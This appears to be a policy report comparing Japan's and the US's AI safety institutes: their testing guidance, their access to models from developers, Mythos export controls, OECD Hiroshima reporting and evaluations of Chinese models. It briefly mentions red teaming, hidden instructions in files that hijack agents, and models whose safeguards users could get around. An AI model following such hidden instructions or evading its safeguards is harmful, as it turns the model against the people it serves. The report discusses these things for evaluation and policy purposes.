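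J-AISI held its first technical workshop with a single foreign institute, South Korea's, on 8 and 9 October 2026. Thirty researchers and engineers took part, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. The Japanese side presented its trials in health care and robotics, and JAI-Trust, a project building benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. The Koreans presented their evaluation work and red teaming of models that handle images or sound as well as text. The two sides also discussed how to evaluate models in several languages and cultures, but they signed no agreement and announced no joint test.

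CAISI has meanwhile worked more closely with Britain, including on the joint exercise that NIST listed in November. The Japanese and US institutes have each found a partner for bilateral technical work, but they have not partnered with each other.

### Two sets of guidance on testing

The institutes also differ in what they tell companies to test. J-AISI published its evaluation and red-teaming guides in September 2024 and revised both in March 2025. The evaluation guide covers what to look for, who should test and when, with examples of risks and test items. Its ten headings include harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and data quality. The red-teaming guide is more practical and describes a complete exercise, from the first risk scenarios to the final report, on a system that looks up outside documents before it answers. The example uses only text, so a company whose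 product accepts images or speech has to plan those attacks itself.

US AISI wrote its guidance on misuse risk for developers of the large models underneath such products. In a draft issued in July 2024 and revised in January 2025, it advised developers to predict how people might misuse a model, decide how much risk they will accept, test for that risk, and release the model only when the safeguards are good enough. The revised draft has separate appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse. CAISI's later draft on benchmark tests covers how to run a test properly, which is where the pilot had problems.

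The software firm behind the hospital's letter-writing tool needs to know whether the tool leaks patients' records or follows instructions hidden in them. J-AISI's guides would therefore help the firm more than the American drafts, which would be more useful to the laboratory that trained the model.

The difference is greatest on chemical and biological risks. In October 2026 the American company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. Each question concerns knowledge with both good and bad uses, and Scale has kept the set secret so that developers cannot train on it. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. On average they answered around half of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even questions they had rated as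 potentially dangerous. Written questions are only indirect evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory, and Scale was reporting on its own product. NIST has also restarted a task group on chemical and biological security in its research consortium.

J-AISI has published nothing comparable. JAI-Trust has eight working groups, on bias, harm from conversations with AI, misinformation, risks in particular fields, rule-breaking prompts, data leaks, agents and security. None is devoted to chemical or biological weapons. Japan's strength is in testing for everyday harms in Japanese. J-AISI's September overview of its partners' work (J-AISI, 2025) describes 1,800 questions and model answers that the National Institute of Informatics wrote by hand. Some are about Japanese crimes that an American tester would be unlikely to think of, such as telephone fraud by callers who pretend to be a relative.

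The two are closer on cyber risk. The White House's voluntary framework of August 2026 concerns the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). J-AISI has measured how well models can develop attack code on a 16-point scale. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22, and GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 2.80, an ability J-AISI called limited. These scores cannot be compared with American results because J-AISI uses its own scale.

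### Could Japan test a frontier model before release?

In early 2026, the Cabinet Office judged that J-AISI could not run its own evaluations, so the attack-code test is progress. But the test needed no special access, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 for free or pay Anthropic to use Opus 4.8. Testing a model before its release takes permission, people and computing power.

Computing power is probably the smallest obstacle. A tester can usually access an unreleased model on the developer's own machines, and J-AISI has new funding for a test bed. Its partners can help with models it has to run itself. The national communications institute, for example, has built trial models with up to 311 billion parameters, not far below the 405 billion of the model in the pilot.

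Staffing is a harder problem. J-AISI's small staff is spread across six teams, and only the technology and security teams work mainly on evaluation methods and attacks. Many of the staff are on loan from ministries and companies. They bring experience but eventually return to their employers, and a company's employee might be an awkward choice to examine a competitor's unreleased model. By comparison, the British team that led the cyber tests ran 130,800 samples for one exercise and then wrote the statistical software for the next.

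Access to models depends on American companies. J-AISI already had a memorandum with Anthropic and added one with OpenAI on 29 May 2026, but it has not announced a test of any unreleased model.

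## How US developers work with Japan's institute

J-AISI's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI cover how to test AI models. Judging by J-AISI's published summaries, neither provides for it to receive a model before release. Both companies let CAISI test unreleased models. In 2026, the Japanese government asked the US government for access to Anthropic's most powerful model.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda

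Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first memorandum on 29 October 2025, the week his company opened its Tokyo office. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) describes the memorandum's purpose as advancing the science of AI evaluation. The two sides exchange information and best practices on how companies can assess their models' capabilities, limitations and risks. They also discuss trends in the technology and support work on tests that could apply internationally. The English summary describes these tests as "tools and benchmarks", while the Japanese one uses a phrase that means common standards. The Japanese wording is more ambitious because a product can fail to meet a standard, whereas a developer can use a shared benchmark without committing to any score.

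Anthropic described the memorandum as collaboration on evaluation methods and on monitoring trends. In the same announcement, it mentioned its formal agreements with CAISI and a joint test of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model by the American and British institutes in November 2024. Anthropic mentioned no past or planned test by J-AISI. It joined the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, a group of supporters that Japan launched in 2024.

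OpenAI signed on 29 May 2026. Its commitment is looser, since the two sides will only "explore opportunities" for cooperation, but it covers more subjects. These are safety evaluation, benchmarking and cybersecurity, along with exchanges of views on safety in particular industries, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026). J-AISI already has working groups on health care and robotics, so it can contribute to those exchanges. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI signed a similar memorandum with South Korea's institute on sharing knowledge and technical information about evaluating AI in high-risk sectors, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026). J-AISI therefore seems to have received roughly what OpenAI offers other institutes in the region.

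Neither summary mentions early access to models, versions without safeguards, the companies' internal test results or reports of serious incidents, all of which an evaluator would want. The full texts may contain more, but J-AISI would have had good reason to announce early access if it had obtained it. Five months after the ruling party called for pre-release evaluations, the summary of the OpenAI memorandum still included no arrangement for them.

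Memoranda of cooperation normally have no legal force, and J-AISI's notices mention no deadlines, required results or penalties. J-AISI could complain if a company stopped sharing useful information, but it would have no obvious way to make the company resume. The memoranda do suit the institute's current job, however. Its July 2026 overview lists three roles, none of which is clearing individual models for release: supporting the government, acting as Japan's hub for AI safety, and helping to build international consensus.

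### What CAISI gets from developers

CAISI's predecessor, US AISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not list the evaluations or give the share that took place before release.

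Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, so an evaluator with only the public version can't easily tell how capable the model would be if someone got around the refusal.

| What the institute can obtain | CAISI | J-AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Models before release | Yes, by agreement | Not in either published summary |
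| Models with reduced or removed safeguards | Yes, frequently | Not in either published summary |
| Released models | Yes, by agreement | As a customer, or by downloading open models |
| Tests in classified settings | Yes, the agreements support them | Not in either published summary |
| Exchange of views on test methods | Yes | Yes |
| Developers with an agreement | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Anthropic, OpenAI |

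Specialists from other US agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. Japan could in principle create an equivalent, since its defence ministry and National Police Agency already take part in J-AISI.

CAISI has no more legal power over developers than J-AISI does, so the difference in how developers work with them comes from what developers expect to gain. In ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that testing for national security risks requires expertise that only the American and British institutes and their partner agencies have. The developers are also American, and their government can restrict their exports, so they have a stronger motive to keep CAISI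 informed than to satisfy J-AISI.

### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

J-AISI has no publicly known memorandum with Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, and its contacts with them are less formal. J-AISI staff held a series of meetings with Microsoft representatives in Europe during fiscal 2025, mainly about standards and certification. Amazon Web Services contributed an account of its practices to the AI Guidelines for Business. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sit with J-AISI on a working group on cyber risks to banks, but Meta does not.

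Microsoft has research agreements with both the American and British institutes. With other countries, it only plans to share priorities and testing methods through the International Network. Google DeepMind went further, promising the British institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" in a memorandum with the UK government. A memorandum can therefore include access even if it is only a statement of intent, so J-AISI's problem is the terms it has been able to negotiate.

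### How Japan got access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding software flaws that the company at first limited it to about 50 organisations, including large American technology companies. Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, were not among them, although attackers could have used a similar model against their systems.

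Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency, called the banks, the Bank of Japan and the Tokyo Stock Exchange together on 24 April. Satsuki Katayama, the minister of finance and financial services, explained her reasoning afterwards in the agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). She said that banks are connected to one another and work in real time, so an attack on one could quickly damage confidence in all of them. The banks told her that there were limits to what each could find out alone. She proposed a working group, which she called a Japanese version of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access for organisations that defend important software.

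A reporter asked whether the group would discuss restricting such models. Katayama replied that this was undecided and that restriction might not be possible, since future systems could be open to everyone, like the Linux operating system. If they were, J-AISI could test them without asking permission, but attackers could use them just as freely.

The group first met on 14 May, two days after Katayama talked with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Tokyo. Okasaka reported for Reuters that it had 36 members and would receive input from the US government. The Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures* (2026) lists twelve technology companies, six of them American: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. J-AISI was one of five public bodies in the group. The agency keeps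 the discussions secret because they involve cybersecurity, so outsiders can't tell what the developers told J-AISI there, or whether it was more than they would share under the memoranda.

Meanwhile the government was trying to get access to the model. It asked the United States to grant the banks access, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). On 15 May, Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, met the chairman of the ruling party's cybersecurity headquarters and promised to cooperate, the chairman told Jiji Press in *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos*. During his visit, Bessent told Katayama that the Japanese government and financial institutions would have access within two weeks, according to Kyodo News' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic's latest AI*. In the meantime, the Financial Services Agency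 urged institutions to take short-term precautions, including the option of suspending their systems.

On 2 June, several days after Bessent's two weeks ran out, Anthropic announced that it had given about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos. Katayama confirmed that the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among them, and said Japan was "very grateful", according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. By then OpenAI had also given major Japanese banks GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with similar abilities, as Kyodo News reported in *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*. News of the banks' access to OpenAI's model came in the week OpenAI signed its memorandum with J-AISI. The timing suggests that OpenAI was competing for Japan's goodwill while Japan still lacked access to Anthropic's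 model.

J-AISI had signed a memorandum with Anthropic more than six months earlier, but public accounts of how Japan gained access focus on Katayama, Bessent and the company. Japan also obtained the model for a different purpose from CAISI's. A bank uses Mythos to find and fix flaws in its own software, while an evaluator tests how much the model would help an attacker and whether its safeguards would prevent that. It is unclear whether J-AISI was among the government bodies that received access.

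### The American limits of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Japan's success, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had just launched Mythos 5, a new version of Mythos, and Fable 5, a related model. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that a particular export needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and access to them.

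The government feared that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic responded by switching off both new models for everyone. On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while the limits on Fable 5 stayed in place. More than 100 American companies and institutions were the first to get access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

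Four days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either family of models. The first and last letters were 18 days apart, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said it would start restoring access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. OpenAI faced milder pressure, a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

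It is not publicly clear whether the Japanese government and banks lost the access they gained on 2 June. Fortune described the shutdown as covering the two new models, while Japan had received the version Anthropic unveiled in April. But Mayer Brown's description of the letter covers Mythos models in general and mentions no exception for allies. Even if Japan kept its access, its banks could not have moved to the newer model until July, later than their American competitors.

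CAISI's parent department can thus stop J-AISI from using the very models for which the two institutes are supposed to develop common tests.

### What an institute without powers can do

Unless the planned amendment to the AI Promotion Act gives the government legal authority over developers, J-AISI's only options are to talk to them, negotiate access by contract, or rely on CAISI's findings.

The memoranda provide for talks, which have some value. J-AISI, a small institute, can learn how the leading laboratories design their tests, and can teach them things such as where their safeguards fail in Japanese. But each company decides what to share, and J-AISI cannot check a company's account of a model it has not seen. It could also adopt the company's methods along with their blind spots. If the talks fail, it will most likely be because they become routine, courteous meetings that neither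 side has a reason to end.

Contractual access to developers' models would let J-AISI form its own judgment of them. Britain's institute has such access, so an institute outside the United States can get it, although Britain has a much larger testing staff to offer. J-AISI lists in-house evaluation capability among its future directions. It would need that capability first, since a developer gains little by giving a model to an institute that can't test it thoroughly. A contract could still fail if the developer delivered the model only a few days before launch, supplied only the version with safeguards, or forbade J-AISI to publish its findings.

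The June order revealed a larger weakness because it applied to foreign persons everywhere. J-AISI's Japanese staff would have needed the US government's permission even if a contract had required Anthropic to let them in. Britain's AI minister also had to confirm that the country would keep its early access to US models after reports that the White House had restricted it, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. If the closest American partner in AI testing has to give such assurances, Japan should not assume that a contract with a company would secure its access.

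Relying on CAISI's tests would cost Japan the least and avoid repeating them. However, NIST describes the developers' agreements as supporting information-sharing and a clear understanding of AI capabilities "in government", meaning the US government. J-AISI has no known arrangement to receive the results, and some of the work is classified. Even the full results would not cover everything J-AISI needs, because CAISI tests for threats to American national security, while J-AISI also needs to know how a model behaves in Japanese, for example with a hospital patient.

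Japan will probably need some of all three, but contractual access for a narrow purpose seems the best use of J-AISI's limited staff. J-AISI could offer to test safeguards in Japanese on the developer's machines shortly before a model's release, and agree in advance on what it may publish. The developers would get a check they may not do well themselves, and J-AISI would not need classified information or a large computing centre. It could propose this under the existing memoranda, starting with the more willing company. An American licence requirement could still interrupt the work, so J-AISI would need to ask the Commerce Department in advance whether its evaluators could keep their access.

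## How companies report under the Hiroshima Process, and what the reports show

Anyone in Japan can read how several American developers say they manage risk, without J-AISI having to negotiate access. The companies answer a common questionnaire from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include Japan and the United States. The questions follow the code of conduct that the G7 agreed in the Hiroshima Process.

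The G7's two main texts from 2023 are a set of guiding principles for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, and a code of conduct that gives developers more detailed guidance in eleven actions. Under the code, developers should look for risks and reduce them throughout a system's life, including before release, and watch for misuse afterwards. They should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, adopt a risk management policy and invest in security. The remaining actions cover ways for users to recognise AI-generated content, safety research, AI for problems such as climate change and health, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. The code is voluntary and sets no thresholds, so a company could endorse it without changing its practices.

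The G7's digital ministers tried to address that weakness in the Trento Declaration of March 2024. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), they wanted a way to monitor how companies applied the code, and Italy, which held the G7 presidency, asked the OECD to develop one. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, at the time of the Paris summit.

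### The questionnaire and how a company files it

An organisation may report if it develops or deploys advanced AI and its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The OECD defines advanced AI so broadly that almost any AI software would qualify. Organisations that have reported include OpenAI, a South Korean preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP. The country rule is stricter and excludes organisations from 13 members of the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, including Indonesia, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). That study, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, is the fullest independent analysis of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework.

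The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions under seven themes, which the OECD has kept:

- *Risk identification and evaluation:* how the company classifies risks, tests for them and uses incident reports.
- *Risk management and information security:* what it does about the risks it finds, and how it protects privacy and its models.
- *Transparency:* what it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits.
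- *Governance and incident management:* who is responsible, and how the company handles and shares incidents.
- *Content authentication:* how users can tell that they are dealing with AI or its output.
- *Research and investment:* what the company does to advance AI safety.
- *Human and global interests:* how it tries to spread the benefits of AI and educate users.

A company must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that it comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They do not assess or verify the substance of the answers. The OECD publishes each report in full under the company's name and tells companies to leave out anything confidential. Companies must report again at least every twelve months.

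A company that commits to the code and submits a report can have its name and logo listed on a page called the HAIP Brand. The OECD does not treat a listing as an endorsement or a certificate of compliance with the code. It may remove a company that misses a year of reporting, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts against what it reported.

### Which companies have reported

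On 30 November 2026 the OECD's public list contained 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. One American entry in each year has no name. Bogen and colleagues include Google in their table of submissions, so the unnamed 2025 entry is Google's, and the 2026 one probably is too. If so, the 60 reports come from 44 organisations, 16 of which reported in both years.

| US developer | 2025 report | 2026 report | Length in 2025 |
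|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 10 pages |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 30 pages |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 60 pages |
| Google | Yes | Probably | 28 pages |
| Amazon | Yes | Not by 30 November | 23 pages |
| Meta | No | No | – |
| xAI | No | No | – |

Of CAISI's five testing partners, all but xAI have reported at least once. Meta has not reported either, although it makes some of the most widely available American models.

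Japanese companies filed nine of the 25 reports in 2025, more than any other country's. They filed eight in 2026, when French organisations led with ten. France held the G7 presidency that year, and the OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire in Paris in May. At the launch, OECD (2026) named about 55 organisations that had pledged to use it. Only about 20 of them had done so by the end of November. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. Anthropic was not on the list but filed a report.

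### What readers of the reports have found

The OECD carried out the first analysis in September 2025, examining 20 reports before Amazon had filed. OECD (2025) found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help people understand how a model behaves. Its summary described "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency". Twenty voluntary reports are weak evidence of such a shift, because companies with something good to report are the most likely to volunteer. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, written for the trade news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted that the reports varied widely, which he attributed partly to the unstructured form. He also noted that companies often mentioned EU legislation as an influence on their governance.

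Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations about why they took part, and held a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. Most of the 11 were Japanese companies, and four were American. Companies' reasons depended on whom they were writing for. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an account of the interviews that shares its title with the Brookings study, identifies five audiences, including international bodies and policymakers. The researchers also suggested ranking or scoring the reports, but participants objected.

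Bogen and colleagues drew on a wider range of evidence, reading 24 reports, collecting 110 survey responses and interviewing designers of the framework, civil society groups and companies. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample leans towards people who already follow AI policy. Even so, about half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail, and awareness is presumably lower among people who don't follow AI policy.

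The main finding was that the reports are hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one concentrated on specific models, and ten mixed the two. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. About a third relied heavily on links to outside material.

The answers were also hard to check. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned, and few gave figures such as error rates, even when they described their red teaming. This was partly because many of the OECD's questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", so a company could answer that it had a privacy policy without explaining how it kept personal details out of a model's output.

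Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the study's contributors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it was published. But the study criticizes large developers most. Bogen and colleagues observed that companies under intense public scrutiny, with enough staff to answer at length, sometimes gave less detail than others and referred readers to documents they controlled.

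### One question, two answers

The first question in the 2025 questionnaire was how an organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". Anthropic and OpenAI both answered it on the evening of 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers to the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on severe risks. OpenAI wrote that it tracks several categories of risk and uses a scorecard to grade both a model's capability and the risk that remains after safeguards. A model that scores "High" on capability requires safeguards. Anthropic's entire answer in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one sentence directing the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on its website.

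OpenAI's answer shows that the company uses a graded scale and that a grade has consequences, which is enough for a reader to ask, for example, which models have scored "High" and on what tests. Anthropic's answer only links to another page. Its classification may be as detailed as OpenAI's, or more so, but the reader has to leave the report to find out. Anthropic can also change the linked page, so someone who follows the link a year later may not find what the company was telling the OECD in April 2025.

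A Japanese official could not tell from the two answers whether a model that OpenAI rates "High" would trigger any safeguard at Anthropic, or which company's limits are stricter. The official also could not tell whether either company follows its own policy, because the OECD checked only that the links opened.

Anthropic answered seven of the eight questions on risk evaluation by pointing to its website. It answered the eighth, on whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, with "yes". It gave more detail elsewhere, explaining, for example, that new staff learn about its policy on severe risks when they join, and that it shares information about threats under an agreement in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Microsoft's report is 60 pages long and Anthropic's is ten, but they could describe equally good or equally bad practice.

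### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Model developers, application developers and deployers now get questions suited to their role. The software firm that makes the hospital's letter-writing tool would no longer have to explain how someone else trained the underlying model. Several questions combine tick boxes with space for a description, and new ones cover AI agents. The OECD aimed the simpler form particularly at small and medium-sized companies (OECD, 2026).

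Four months earlier, Bogen and colleagues had recommended questions for each role and a mix of structured and open answers. They had also asked for more figures, and for companies to disclose which parts of a report outsiders had audited, who the auditors were and what they found. The OECD's summary of the changes does not mention additional figures or audit disclosures.

The new form makes it possible to count responses. OECD's *Inside AI risk management* covers the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. A second post, OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, breaks down what they reported about agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects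 to. A test of the model alone could miss hidden instructions in files, like those in the International Network's exercise on agents.

These counts are more useful than anything readers could extract from the 2025 reports, but they are still counts of what organisations claim. An organisation that ticks the box for system-level assessment may have a team of specialists or a two-page checklist, and readers have to use the free text to tell which.

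The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next full analysis. It has since moved the cut-off to 15 January 2027, perhaps because so many of the organisations that pledged had not yet reported.

### One report for two countries

The framework appeals to Japan and the United States because it requires very little of either government. An American company files one report, under a code that Japan started, with a body to which both countries belong. The Japanese ministries, J-AISI and the company's Japanese customers can all read it. Congress does not have to pass a law, and the company does not have to negotiate with Tokyo. Trump's reversal of Biden's order ended compulsory reporting to the US government. Within four months, four of the largest American developers had published Hiroshima reports. These reports are public, but they contain far less information than the order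 had required developers to give the government.

This link has also held up while others weakened. The Technology Prosperity Deal of October 2025 left out the Hiroshima Process, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft reported again in 2026. Japan promotes the framework through companies as well as governments. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, Japan's communications ministry hosted an event in New Delhi in February 2026 with the OECD, Microsoft and the Indian firm Infosys on how common reporting could support national policies.

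Companies can often reuse work they have done for other regimes. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, it found that the EU rules cover the topics of 80% of the questions, and that 58% of those questions, or a little under half of the total, align strongly or partly with the rules. An American developer that already prepares evidence for the EU can therefore reuse it for a good part of its Hiroshima report.

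The obvious objection to these reports is that each company chooses what to include and nobody audits it. Defenders can fairly answer that a signed public statement is something to hold a company to, and that the OECD can ask for supporting material that it doesn't publish. But the OECD has promised not to verify the substance of the reports, so an inaccurate one would probably come to light only through a journalist, a former employee or an accident. J-AISI could partly address this with few resources by testing one claim from an American report, such as how well a model resists attempts to make it break its rules, in Japanese on the public version of the model.

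The objection that few companies have filed reports is weaker than it was. In *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, the business magazine Alliancy called the first year's total modest for an initiative backed by the leading economies. The total has since more than doubled, though many of the newcomers are small French firms that have little bearing on frontier oversight. A report from Meta or xAI would matter more to J-AISI than twenty from software companies in Paris.

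Companies face little consequence for not reporting. Amazon's report was more than a year old at the end of November, and the most the OECD can do is remove the company's name from a web page. Salesforce, an American software company that reports every year, argues in OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that the framework reduces the fragmentation of AI rules and rewards companies for being open, though it has an interest in saying so. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also passes on participants' reports of internal benefits, and Bogen and colleagues found that some companies used the exercise to spot gaps and settle who was responsible for what. These benefits are good reasons to report, but only for companies that are already careful.

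Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments and large customers could count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. Japan's government is well placed to try this because it chooses the models behind GENAI, its service for public employees. It could ask bidders for a current Hiroshima report without changing any law. Rewarding good reports would also require defining what makes a report good, and the companies that opposed scoring would probably oppose that too.

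### Japan's push, and Anthropic's proposal

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi put the Hiroshima Process back on the diplomatic agenda on 9 November 2026, at the French-hosted meeting where she warned of loss of control. She called it a common foundation for AI governance and said Japan would urge other countries to use it effectively so that the framework could keep up with new problems, according to ASCII.jp (2026). She did not explain what effective use would involve. G7 ministers had agreed in October to consider common methods of assessing AI risks, and that work would be a natural place for Japan to make a proposal.

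Two days later, Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary made a more concrete proposal. It was one of six companies that gave their views to a working group on the AI Promotion Act, convened by Japan's Cabinet Office. Anthropic said that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough, and supported clear rules and government oversight limited to developers of the most advanced models. It wanted a single model evaluation and a single report to be valid in several countries, so it proposed that a report under the Hiroshima Process should count towards the reporting duties that the government plans to put into law.

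The idea would fix the framework's biggest weakness by giving companies that already had to report to the Japanese government a good reason to file with the OECD as well. Meta and xAI might then file for the first time. The working group's draft outline of 18 November allows for this, since it calls for consistency with foreign rules and for procedures that do not duplicate those under other laws.

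But the present reports could replace only a small part of the information Japan wants. The planned duties include reporting serious harm and answering the government's requests for information. An annual report would come too late to notify the government of serious harm, and the OECD tells companies to leave out the confidential details that officials would need when they request information. The OECD also states that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework, so Japan would have to write its own rules accepting the reports and decide what counts as an adequate answer. Anthropic's 2025 report would have been a poor starting point because most of its answers about risk only direct readers to a website.

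A workable version would probably limit the equivalence to a developer's general description of its risk management, require the answers to appear in the report itself, and add a confidential annex for the Japanese government. The company would still write one main document for both countries. J-AISI would be the natural body to read the annex, which would give it information about American models that neither of its memoranda is known to provide.

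## How each government assesses Chinese models

J-AISI can examine the leading Chinese models without a memorandum or export licence because most Chinese developers publish their models' weights. CAISI has access to American models that J-AISI does not, but the two institutes have the same access to Chinese models. By October 2026 both had run the same test on the same Chinese model, apparently without planning it together, although their governments' approaches had differed much more at first.

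### First reactions to DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. It cost less to use than similar American models and upended stock markets, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). DeepSeek's app and website sent users' questions to the company's servers, but people could also download the weights and run the model on their own computers without sending DeepSeek anything.

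Japan's first official warnings were about the DeepSeek app. On 3 February the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, warned that DeepSeek stored users' data on servers in China, where Chinese law applied to it. Three days later the secretariat for the government's digital policy reminded ministries that officials may not, as a rule, enter confidential information into services offered on standard terms, and told them to consult the Digital Agency and the government's cybersecurity centre about using such tools at work. Neither notice banned DeepSeek or assessed its models. Itsunori Onodera, then policy chief of the ruling party, raised another concern in parliament, saying that DeepSeek had described the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims, as Chinese territory.

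American officials responded first with bans. The Navy and NASA told staff not to use DeepSeek, and Texas barred it from state government devices on 31 January. In February, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives proposed the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. In June, members of both parties proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from buying AI made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Congress then included a Defense Department ban in its annual defence act for fiscal 2026.

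Banning an app from government phones does little to limit the use of Chinese models that software firms have built into their products. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already used Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use was hard to track.

### CAISI's evaluations, newest first

The White House told CAISI in July 2025 to evaluate Chinese frontier models. It has assessed at least six releases since.

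| Published | Chinese models | US models compared | Subjects besides capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| By October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | "Leading US systems" in press accounts | – |
| July 2026, with Britain | Kimi K3 | Not named | Safeguards |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Hijacking, safeguards |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Cost |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Censorship, adoption |
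| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Cost, hijacking, safeguards, censorship, adoption |

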